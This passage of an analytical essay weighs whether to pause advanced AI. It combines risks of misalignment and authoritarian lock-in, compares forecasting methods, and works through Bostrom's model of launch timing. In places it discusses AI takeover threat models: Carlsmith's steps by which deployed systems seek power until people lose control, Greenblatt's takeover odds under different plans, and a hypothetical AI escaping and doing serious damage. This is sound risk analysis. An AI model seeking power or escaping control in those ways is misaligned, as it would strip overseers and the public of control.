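Caplan gave an early estimate in his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", which he quotes in Econlib (2008). He puts the chance at 5% that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He reached this by judgement and admits that it involves guesswork. He also gives conditional probabilities, reproduced in the current edition of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*:

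| Condition | Caplan's probability |
| --- | --- |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
| No condition | 5% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| Only one country remains | 25% |

The two figures for genetic screening suit the decision tree better than the 5% figure because they cover the same technology with and without regulation. In Caplan's estimates, regulation more than triples the risk. But he was thinking of a government that could use screening to breed obedience, so we can't assume the same ratio for AI. Conditional probabilities also don't prove cause and effect. For example, a world might have come under one government through conquest, which would make tyranny likely whatever form of government followed.

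80,000 Hours estimates the risk of permanent authoritarian rule over about a century at roughly 0.3%. It multiplies three guesses: a 25% chance that technology makes such rule possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries to achieve it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. The last guess is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. If it were 50%, the total would be 3.1%. Regulation could raise the risk by giving a would-be dictator better surveillance, or lower it by preventing any one person from controlling the strongest AI.

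According to The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson estimates a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years, compared with perhaps 2% for a coup without AI. This is also a personal judgement. The eight-point gap is the effect of AI, so it can't be used as the effect of regulation. A coup also doesn't always lead to an authoritarian outcome, because the new regime might fall or control only one country.

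The largest figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. Participants rated the risks within their own expertise, saw one another's anonymous reasons and could revise their answers. On average, they estimated an 18% chance (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards, and an 11% chance with pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards.

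These estimates cover outcomes both with and without action, but the event is much milder than lasting tyranny. The category includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and financial losses above $100 billion count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues described the safeguards only briefly, so experts may have imagined different policies, and the question did not mention delay.

To compare the estimates, the last column below converts each one to a constant yearly hazard rate. None of the sources makes this conversion.

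| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability | Yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caplan | World totalitarian government lasting 1,000 years or more | 1,000 years | 5% | 0.005% |
| 80,000 Hours | Stable totalitarianism | About 100 years | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| Davidson | AI-enabled coup | 30 years | 10% | 0.35% |
| Saeri and colleagues, no new safeguards | Catastrophic harm from power centralisation | 5 years | 18% | 4.0% |
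| Saeri and colleagues, pragmatic safeguards | The same | 5 years | 11% | 2.3% |

The rates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, mostly because they are for very different events. The low rates may also be misleading for a decision about the next decade, because the danger could be concentrated in the years when AI first becomes powerful enough to replace soldiers and officials.

### How bad and how lasting

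An authoritarian outcome could be anything from a comfortable life without a vote to permanent terror, and *v* depends on which one people expect. 80,000 Hours considers some reasons for hope but finds them weak. AI might make everyone rich if the rulers allowed it. A completely secure ruler would have less reason to torture dissidents or censor the press, although spite and ideology would remain as motives. The ruler might even be benevolent. However, people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, and secure rulers lose nothing by breaking their promises. Even a benevolent dictator would leave most people without political power and might make one person's moral mistakes permanent.

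In the comments on Tabarrok's post, one person wrote that people who push for totalitarianism have never lived under it, and that extinction would be better than a stagnant totalitarian state, which implies a negative *v*. The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that he arguably has lived under totalitarianism. He thinks AGI makes it more likely and supports a pause partly to gain time to prevent it. Experience or horror of tyranny therefore doesn't settle the policy question, which still depends on whether regulation raises or lowers *a*.

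How long a regime lasts affects *v* as much as how cruel it is. Caplan observed in Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and asked whether this was inherent or an accident. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet regime killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China changed course after Mao. 80,000 Hours names three things that have ended or softened such regimes: foreign enemies, resistance at home, and the death of the leader. AI could remove all three. A state far ahead in AI could defeat its rivals, automated surveillance could find resistance before it grew, and an AI system could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator died. Strikes and uprisings would also become less effective if the economy and army no longer needed people.

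Under Toby Ord's definition, quoted in the earlier edition of 80,000 Hours' profile, a dystopia is an existential catastrophe if it closes off almost all of humanity's potential, even if it eventually ends. If humanity can still build a good future afterwards, Ord calls the period a dark age instead.

A simple extension to the tree, which is not Ord's, can include this distinction. Let *q* be the chance that humanity recovers fully, and let *w* be the value of a tyranny from which it never recovers. Ignoring the harm done before recovery, *v* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*w*. In the earlier worked example, with *w* at −0.5 and no chance of recovery, regulation broke even when *a* was 15.5%. If *q* is 50%, *v* rises to 0.25 and the break-even value of *a* rises to 21.9%.

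Ignoring the harm before recovery makes sense only on an impersonal view. A tyranny of 200 years is short compared with a future of millions of years, so *v* could be close to 1 if recovery were certain. On this view, a longer future makes a temporary tyranny less important and a permanent one more important. On a person-affecting view, *v* could be near 0 or negative, because everyone alive today might spend the rest of their lives under the tyranny, and recovery in 200 years would not help them.

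### Adding authoritarian risk to the waiting rule

Published models of delay that combine the risks of misalignment and authoritarian rule are hard to find. *Misalignment or misuse?* discusses the tradeoff without assigning numbers to it. Saeri and colleagues' survey gives expert estimates for both risks. The experts expected pragmatic safeguards to cut the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment by eight percentage points, to 9%, and also to reduce the risk from power centralisation. This suggests that some policies can reduce both risks, but the survey does not combine them or estimate how either changes with the length of a delay.

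Binder's rule, which is to launch once AI risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*), can combine them if *h* includes *g*, the yearly hazard that the enforcers establish lasting tyranny. This extension is not Binder's, and the numbers below are illustrative. AI risk starts at 20%, *r* is 0.105, other catastrophes add 0.1% a year to *h*, and tyranny has a value of 0.

| Total yearly hazard, *h* | AI risk at which to launch | Best wait | Chance of a good future |
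| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% (no authoritarian hazard) | 0.9% | 29 years | 96.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.5% | 14 years | 89.0% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 7.9 years | 84.3% |
| 2% | 16.0% | 2.1 years | 80.5% |
| 5% | 32.3% | None | 80.0% |

If the total hazard of authoritarian rule is 1% a year, the best pause lasts 7.9 years. It cuts AI risk from 20% to 8.7% but brings a 6.9% chance of authoritarian rule. A government that ignored the political hazard and waited 29 years would have a 74% chance of a good future, which is lower than if it had launched AI immediately. No delay is worthwhile when the hazard exceeds 2.6% a year.

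The starting AI risk also matters a great deal. If it were 50%, a pause would be worthwhile as long as the hazard was below 10.5% a year, and with a hazard of 5% a year the best wait would be about four years.

In the 1% case, the authoritarian part of the hazard is 0.9% a year, roughly two and a half times the average rate implied by Davidson's estimate for AI-enabled coups. In the 2.6% case, the authoritarian part would have to be about seven times that rate. Davidson's estimate includes coups unrelated to a pause, so we can't use it to tell whether enforcement would be this dangerous. But the comparison gives some sense of how pessimistic a person must be about the enforcers to reject even a short pause.

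If tyranny has some value other than 0, the worlds that fall into it contribute *vg* a year to the benefit of waiting. The launch condition becomes

***p* = (*h* − *vg*)/(*h* + *r*)**

With the total hazard still at 1%, a *v* of 0.5 lengthens the best pause from 7.9 years to 13.6, and a *v* of −0.5 shortens it to 4.4.

All these results assume that the authoritarian hazard ends when the pause does. If the government kept its powers after launch and the hazard continued at 0.9% a year, about six more years would cancel the entire gain from the best pause. An effective sunset clause could therefore matter more than the exact launch date. The hazard might also grow during the pause as enforcement became more intrusive, which would favour a shorter wait than the table shows.

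Launching AI could also lead to tyranny. If that risk is the same on every launch date and tyranny is worth 0, it lowers the value of every option by the same proportion, so the best date does not change. But people could use a pause to make coups harder as well as to make AI safer. Suppose that launching today carries a 10% risk of a later seizure of power, and new safeguards reduce this risk at a continuous rate of 5% a year. If the total hazard during the pause is 1% a year, the best wait grows from 7.9 years to about 11. A pause remains worthwhile up to a hazard of 3.2% a year.

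## How the conditional probabilities are estimated

We can't estimate the probabilities in the decision tree from past cases, because nobody has built AGI yet under any policy. A city considering a lower speed limit, by contrast, can count crashes in cities that already have one.

Besides lacking data, analysts of advanced AI can't list all the events that need probabilities, as *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out. Drug regulators, by contrast, may not know how often a new pill will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it. The paper suggests that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each one is. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads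 radioactive caesium over Atlanta, with the street corner and wind direction specified, but they didn't estimate the probability of the attack, which the tree requires.

So every published value of *m* is somebody's judgement. The methods differ in whom they ask and how they break up the question.

### Surveys and tournaments

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. According to *GPS-Bench* (2026), which cites their results, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and the mean was 16%. The median was 10% for a question about people failing to control advanced AI, so the wording of the question may change the median by a factor of two.

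These figures also aren't conditional on either branch of the tree. A respondent who expects governments to regulate AI has already counted some of the benefit of regulation, so their answer is a mixture of *m*₀ and *m*₁.

Saeri and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for estimates with and without new safeguards. Of the 24 risks, the panel gave AI with dangerous capabilities one of the highest probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030, at 21.5% without new safeguards (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The interval shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, and the true risk could easily lie outside it. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their severity scale may be inconsistent. It puts authoritarian lock-in at the same level as a million deaths, although lock-in might belong at the level of more than 100 million deaths.

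Forecasting tournaments also give participants incentives and have them argue with each other. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar describes, 80 superforecasters (generalists with excellent records on short-range questions) and 89 experts made forecasts in four stages between June and October. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

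Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay forecasters for accuracy. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that the organisers used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions. This method rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, which gives them a reason to think carefully but doesn't penalise mistakes they all share.

The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) studied a question closer to the one in the decision tree. They built four scenarios set in 2030 and asked workshop participants about AI risk and policy. Only around 20 people took part, and on average five or six answered each question. The organisers warn against treating the forecasts as fully authoritative.

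### Breaking the risk into steps

Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, given that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, acts and understands strategy at a high level | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
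| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until people permanently lose power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Dividing the estimate into steps helps with policy because it shows which probabilities a delay might change. For example, if extra research cut the third step from 40% to 30% and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 5.1% to 3.9%. A critic could dispute only that number and accept the other five. But a delay would probably change several steps, since people could use the time both to make AI safer and to prepare for systems that seek power.

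Multiplying a long chain of conditional probabilities tends to make the final probability too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. With even odds at each stage, Trump's chance was about 2%, but he won the nomination.

One reason these estimates can come out too low is that people avoid probabilities close to 100%. If six steps each have a true probability of 95%, the whole chain has a 74% chance, but someone who cautiously writes down 80% for each step gets 26%.

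The steps also depend on each other. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has an average chance of 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. The correct probability of all three is 36.5%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Carlsmith's instruction to assume the earlier steps have happened avoids this error in principle. In practice, it is hard to assume that three alarming things have happened and judge the fourth without slipping back to today's expectations.

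A chain of conditional probabilities also leaves out other routes to the same result. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecasting system that gave a 7% chance that American respiratory infections would halve by 2040, because vaccines, funding and public adoption would all have to go well. Its explanation left out the possibility that far more advanced AI would speed up the research, which may be the most likely way for infections to halve.

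One way to check the estimate is to write a similar chain for a good future. Six steps at a cautious 80% each also give 26%. If catastrophe and a good future are the only possible outcomes, the two estimates leave 48% of the probability unaccounted for.

### Conditional trees and Bayesian networks

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has also asked people directly how one event would change the chance of another. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100, then named earlier events that would change that estimate. The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions and put a selection to eight superforecasters and eleven experts who were worried about AI. For each question, these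 participants estimated the chance of the event and the chance of extinction if it happened.

One question was whether AI systems would, by 2030, be shutting many people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or housing. The experts gave this a 37% chance, and if it happened, it would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 1.9. The superforecasters gave it a 16% chance, and their average multiplier was 13.4. Nearly all of that average came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise extinction risk from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven multipliers averaged about 1, or no change.

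The study also shows how much ignoring the dependence between events can distort an estimate. The researchers picked four bad events that the superforecasters had found informative, with average multipliers of 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. Multiplying these gives a factor of about 1,400, which would raise a risk of 0.25% above 100%. When the researchers instead asked seven superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of the events, the factor for all four happening was 10.7. If none happened, the risk fell to 0.3 times its starting value.

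A conditional tree is a simple kind of Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each variable to those it directly affects. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. When new evidence arrives about one variable, the network updates the probabilities of all the others. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using such networks to judge when AI makes cyberattacks too dangerous, with phishing as a worked example. The networks' inputs would include benchmark scores and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm.

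Probabilities are much easier to estimate for phishing than for AGI, because phishing happens every day and analysts can check many of the numbers. For a network about regulation and catastrophe, they would have to fill most of the tables with opinion. The tables also grow quickly. If catastrophe depends directly on ten yes-or-no variables, someone must supply 1,024 probabilities. The network does give analysts a place to record why regulation happens, which matters a great deal.

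### The risk that regulation causes

A government wants to know how much regulation would change the risk. Most conditional forecasts instead estimate how risky the world would be if we learned that regulation had passed. Regulation can lower the risk even when news of its passage should raise our estimate of the risk, because frightening events make governments more likely to regulate.

An illustrative network has three variables: crisis, regulation and catastrophe. A crisis, such as an AI system escaping and doing serious damage, would show that alignment is going badly. It would also affect the chances of both regulation and catastrophe.

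| | Crisis | No crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that regulation passes | 80% | 20% |
| Catastrophe risk without regulation | 40% | 10% |
| Catastrophe risk with regulation | 30% | 7.5% |

Regulation cuts the risk by a quarter in both kinds of world. Now suppose a forecaster estimates the risk given regulation. Regulation passes in 24% of all worlds after a crisis (0.3 × 0.8) and in 14% without one (0.7 × 0.2), or 38% in total. The risk among these worlds is

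(0.24 × 30% + 0.14 × 7.5%)/0.38 = **21.7%**

In the other 62% of worlds, regulation doesn't pass, and the risk is

(0.06 × 40% + 0.56 × 10%)/0.62 = **12.9%**

Regulation appears to raise the risk by almost nine points because 63% of the regulated worlds have had a crisis, compared with 10% of the unregulated ones. Similarly, people who have just seen a doctor are sicker on average than people who haven't.

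To find the effect of regulation, we have to keep the chance of a crisis at 30% and change only the policy:

- Without regulation anywhere, the risk is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = **19%**.
- With regulation everywhere, it is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 7.5% = **14.25%**.

Imposing regulation therefore lowers the risk by 4.75 points. Only these last two figures belong in the decision tree as *m*₀ and *m*₁. With these values, and with *a*₀ at 10% and *v* at 0, regulation is worthwhile as long as *a*₁ stays below 15.0%. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ were 12.9% and 21.7% instead, regulation would not be worthwhile even if it removed all risk of authoritarian rule.

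The bias can also favor regulation. Careful, well-governed countries may be more likely to regulate AI and also more likely to handle it well without a law. A forecaster who compares them with reckless countries will overestimate how much the law helps.

McCaslin and colleagues did not restrict their trees to causes, so an event can change a forecast just by being evidence of something else. The superforecasters would lower their estimate of extinction risk by about a fifth if they learned that no aligned AGI existed by 2070. Failing to align AGI can't make people safer, but the researchers suggest that respondents took the news as a sign that nobody had built AGI of any kind.

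The same question arises for Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who has estimated the risk under several policies. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts futures by how much political will there is to deal with the problem:

| Plan | What happens | Rough chance of AI takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | A strong international agreement allows a long slowdown | 7% |
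| B | The US government helps American companies gain one to three years for safety | 13% |
| C | The leading company spends much of a lead of several months on safety | 20% |
| D | The leading company mostly ignores the problem, but a few dozen employees at most work on it | 45% |

These estimates are unusually useful because one person made them all, with the same idea of takeover in mind. But the 38-point gap between Plans A and D probably reflects more than the effect of a treaty, since a world with enough political will for Plan A would likely differ in other ways. Its companies might be more careful, or a crisis might have shown that alignment is harder than expected. To use the figures in the tree, Greenblatt would have to estimate how much a treaty would change the risk in a world that otherwise looked like Plan D.

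*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains why prediction markets can't solve this problem. A market can pay out only on observable events, and nobody observes what would have happened if the government had made the other choice. In the crisis example, a perfectly accurate market would price catastrophe at 21.7% if the government regulates and 12.9% if it doesn't. A legislator who mistook this difference for the effect of regulation would wrongly vote against it.

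AI forecasters may do better than people. Alexander reports that the experts he consulted see a causal forecast as a combination of many conditional ones. The forecaster adds every variable that might affect both the policy and the outcome, then compares cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no variables would be far too much work for people, but an AI system can handle them with some extra computation. The choice of variables still needs care, because if regulation works by giving safety researchers more time, holding their progress fixed will hide the benefit.

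There isn't much evidence yet on how well AI systems estimate conditional probabilities. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It is now testing them on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with a real country.

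### Dependence between the two risks

Misalignment and authoritarian risk can also depend on each other, even when the causal estimates are right. Suppose we don't know how competent a regulator will be, and *m*₁ and *a*₁ are 10% and 5% with a competent regulator but 40% and 25% with an incompetent one. If the two kinds of regulator are equally likely, the averages are 25% and 15%, which give an expected value of 0.638 when *v* is 0. The correct figure is 0.653, the average of the expected values for the two cases.

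The error comes from averaging *a*₁ over all worlds. This probability applies only to worlds that avoid catastrophe, and a larger share of those have a competent regulator, so the right average is 13%. The difference of 1.5 points matters because the whole advantage of regulation in the first worked example was only 2.9 points. It is safer to calculate the expected value for each kind of world and then average the results.

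### Combining forecasters who disagree

The experts in the conditional trees study put the chance of extinction from AI at 16.8% on average, 67 times the superforecasters' 0.25%. This gap remained even though all eight superforecasters had already taken part in a project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes that project.

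How we should combine such numbers depends partly on why people disagree. If we think one group has the right picture of the world but don't know which, we should take the ordinary average, 8.5%. If we think both groups are making noisy estimates from the same evidence, there is a case for averaging on a logarithmic scale. The usual way is to turn each probability into odds, multiply the odds and take the square root, which gives 2.2%.

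The table shows how much the choice matters. For illustration, it assumes that regulation cuts *m* by a quarter, that *a*₀ is 10% and that *v* is 0. Here *m* covers only extinction because that was the question in the study.

| Estimate of *m* without regulation | Value | Highest *a* at which regulation breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned experts | 16.8% | 14.3% |
| Ordinary average | 8.5% | 12.0% |
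| Average of odds | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 10.1% |

A policy that raised authoritarian risk by one percentage point would pass under the ordinary average but fail under the average of odds. The ordinary average seems the better choice for a decision based on expected value when the groups have such different theories, although it lets extreme answers dominate. McCaslin and colleagues still used it, reasoning that one unusual person in a small group may represent a real faction outside the group.

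Another approach is to give more weight to forecasters with good records. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of AI forecasting bots with ten professional human forecasters. The team of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. Choosing the best forecasters can improve accuracy more than adding extra ones, but only where enough questions have been settled to identify them.

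Anyone combining estimates also has to avoid counting the same judgement twice. For example, the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much risk falls, so it isn't independent support for that group's view.

### What track records can tell us

Forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress recently. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

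Todd's record is typical of the better forecasters. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Even that summer, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave it a 5% chance of happening in 2026.

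Other evidence is more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that one-year forecasts were mostly close. The median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters missed by the most on the hacking test Cybench, where they were 20 points too low. An earlier Open Philanthropy study of Metaculus forecasts found that people underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

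Some forecasters have instead overestimated AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later revised to 75%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark-based forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research work.

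Todd's results give some reason to doubt the superforecasters' 0.25%. The group that gives the lowest extinction risk also did worst at predicting AI progress, and people who expect AI to advance slowly have less reason to worry about it. But it is hard to tell how much to correct the estimate, because faster progress leaves less time for alignment but may also bring AI systems that can help with the research. Accuracy in predicting a mathematics benchmark doesn't show which effect is larger.

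Extinction by 2100 is hard to forecast partly because the date is more than seventy years away. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away. That is an impressive advantage, but only of eight months. Short-range forecasters can also do well by assuming that recent trends will continue, but the danger from superintelligence would come from a situation with no precedent.

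Forecasters also get little feedback on these estimates. Nobody will be left to score them if humanity doesn't survive, and survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' 0.25% over the experts' 16.8%. The superforecasters gave survival a 99.75% chance and the experts gave it 83.2%, so that outcome would favour the superforecasters by a factor of just 1.2.

Conditional forecasts are even harder to check, because at most one of the alternatives happens. If the United States passes a law that delays AGI and no catastrophe follows, we will not find out what would have happened without the law. Greenblatt came second out of 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. That is a good reason to take seriously his views on what AI will be able to do next year, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the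 risk under a treaty would be 7% or 20%, because no contest has ever settled a question like that.

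## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

In Binder's model, waiting does little harm because humanity is unlikely to die out in any given year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a person-affecting view, where waiting matters more because individual people are much more likely to die. He calculates which launch date would give the people alive today the longest and best lives. For many inputs, the best choice is a pause of a few months or years, or no pause at all, even if superintelligence has a substantial chance of killing everyone.

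Bostrom does not say that this view is right overall. In 2003 he argued that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. He leaves a new impersonal analysis for later work. He treats the launch as a single event, although he accepts that companies may deploy superintelligence gradually.

### Launching now or never

In the first model, the only options are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73 and rounding. He assumes that medicine developed with superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which would give people an average of 1,400 more years.

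If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97.1%. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the limit rises to 98.6%. The limit depends much more on how far medicine advances. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people live 60 more years instead of 40, and the quality of life stays the same, the limit falls to 33.3%.

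The 97% figure is the risk at which launching now and never launching break even. It does not mean that a 97% risk is acceptable, or that launching at that risk is better than waiting for a safer system. The figure refers to the chance that AI kills everyone. Bostrom notes that some or all people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than 97%. Survival alone would not reassure anyone who considers permanent loss of human control a catastrophe in itself.

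### Choosing a launch date

The second model lets people wait while research makes AI safer. It uses these quantities:

- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.
- *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate of safety progress, as in Binder's model, so the risk after *t* years is again *p*₀·exp(−*rt*).

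(In the decision tree, *m*₀ and *m*₁ were probabilities of a misalignment catastrophe. In this section they are death rates, as in Bostrom's paper.)

A person's expected remaining years of life, if the launch happens at time *t*, are

**(1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀·exp(−*rt*))/*m*₁**

The first term is the number of years lived before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

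To find the best date, write *p* for the risk at time *t* and differentiate. Waiting a little longer helps as long as

*rp* + *m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *p*)

On the left, *rp* is the risk that research removes per year, and *m*₁ is a small credit for the ordinary life people enjoy while they wait. The right side is the yearly chance of dying just before a launch that would have gone well. The two sides are equal when *p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), and solving for the time at which the risk falls to this level gives

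**Best wait = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]**

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is 0.105, as before, and the risk at which to launch is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%.

- If the initial risk is 5%, it is already below the target, so the best wait is zero.
- If it is 20%, the best wait is ln(0.20/0.186)/0.105, or about 8 months.
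- If it is 50%, the best wait is ln(0.50/0.186)/0.105, or about 9.4 years.

Binder's formula gave a wait of 29 years for the same 20% risk and rate of progress. Nearly all the difference comes from using a death rate of 2.5% a year instead of a 0.1% chance that humanity is destroyed.

By Bostrom's formula, the 8-month pause adds less than a year to the 1,120-year life expectancy of the people it is meant to help. If the initial risk is 50%, waiting 9.4 years raises life expectancy much more, from 700 to about 910 years. But a fifth of the people now alive would die during the wait, and the launch would still have an 18.6% chance of killing everyone else.

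### How fast people die while they wait

Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% matches the average remaining lifespan but overstates deaths in the early years, when a short pause would take place. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year, but Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people are young enough to survive a ten-year pause.

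The launch condition still works if the death rate changes, as long as *m*₀ is the current rate among the people alive at the start. The following calculation is not Bostrom's. If the rate stayed at 0.76% a year, it would be best to launch once the risk fell to 6.1% instead of 18.6%. With an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait would be about 11 years instead of 8 months. The actual best wait would be somewhat shorter, because the group would age and its death rate would rise. But this change alone makes a pause of several years look much better, even on a strictly person-affecting view.

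### Why very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch

The table gives the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a range of initial risks. The second column, calculated from the formula, shows the risk at which to launch. For an initial risk of 95% in the 1% row, the table uses 31.4 years, the result of the paper's formula, instead of the 14.3 years printed in the paper.

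| Yearly safety progress | Risk at which to launch | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 93.4% | At once | At once | At once | At once | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | At once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
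| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

When safety research progresses very slowly, a year of waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths during that year, so people should accept a high risk and launch. When it progresses very fast, they should wait until the risk is low, which takes only a year or two. Long waits are best at intermediate rates, where the research is worth waiting for but takes a long time.

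At 1% progress a year and a 50% initial risk, the formula favours launching at once, with even odds of killing everyone. Many people will find this hard to accept. On Bostrom's assumptions, believing that alignment research is hopeless is a reason to stop waiting and launch, unless the risk is above 97.1%, though someone with that belief might see it as a reason never to build superintelligence.

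### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

The basic model gives a year of life the same weight whether it is lived next year or in the year 3000. Bostrom then adds a 3% annual discount rate for pure time preference, which means caring less about something only because it happens later. At this rate, a year of life about 23 years from now counts half as much as a year of life today.

Discounting reduces the value of the 1,400 years after a successful launch to about 33 discounted years, compared with 18 for the 40 years people can expect without it. Life after a successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as ordinary life, down from 35 times as much. In a choice between launching now and never, the highest tolerable risk falls from 97% to 44%. These figures follow from Bostrom's equations, though he does not state them. If progress is 1% a year and the initial risk is 50%,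 discounting increases the best wait from zero to 29 years.

He then supposes that life after launch is twice as good as life now, which shortens the waits again. With 3% discounting and 10% progress, people facing a 50% risk should wait 6.7 years if life becomes twice as good and 4.1 years if it becomes ten times as good. By his limiting formula, they should still wait about 3.6 years even if it becomes infinitely good. A better life after launch makes it more important to live until the launch, but also more important that the launch succeeds.

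A large enough improvement in quality of life also reverses the effect of discounting. With no improvement, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait at 50% risk from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life becomes twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people do not want to put off the better life.

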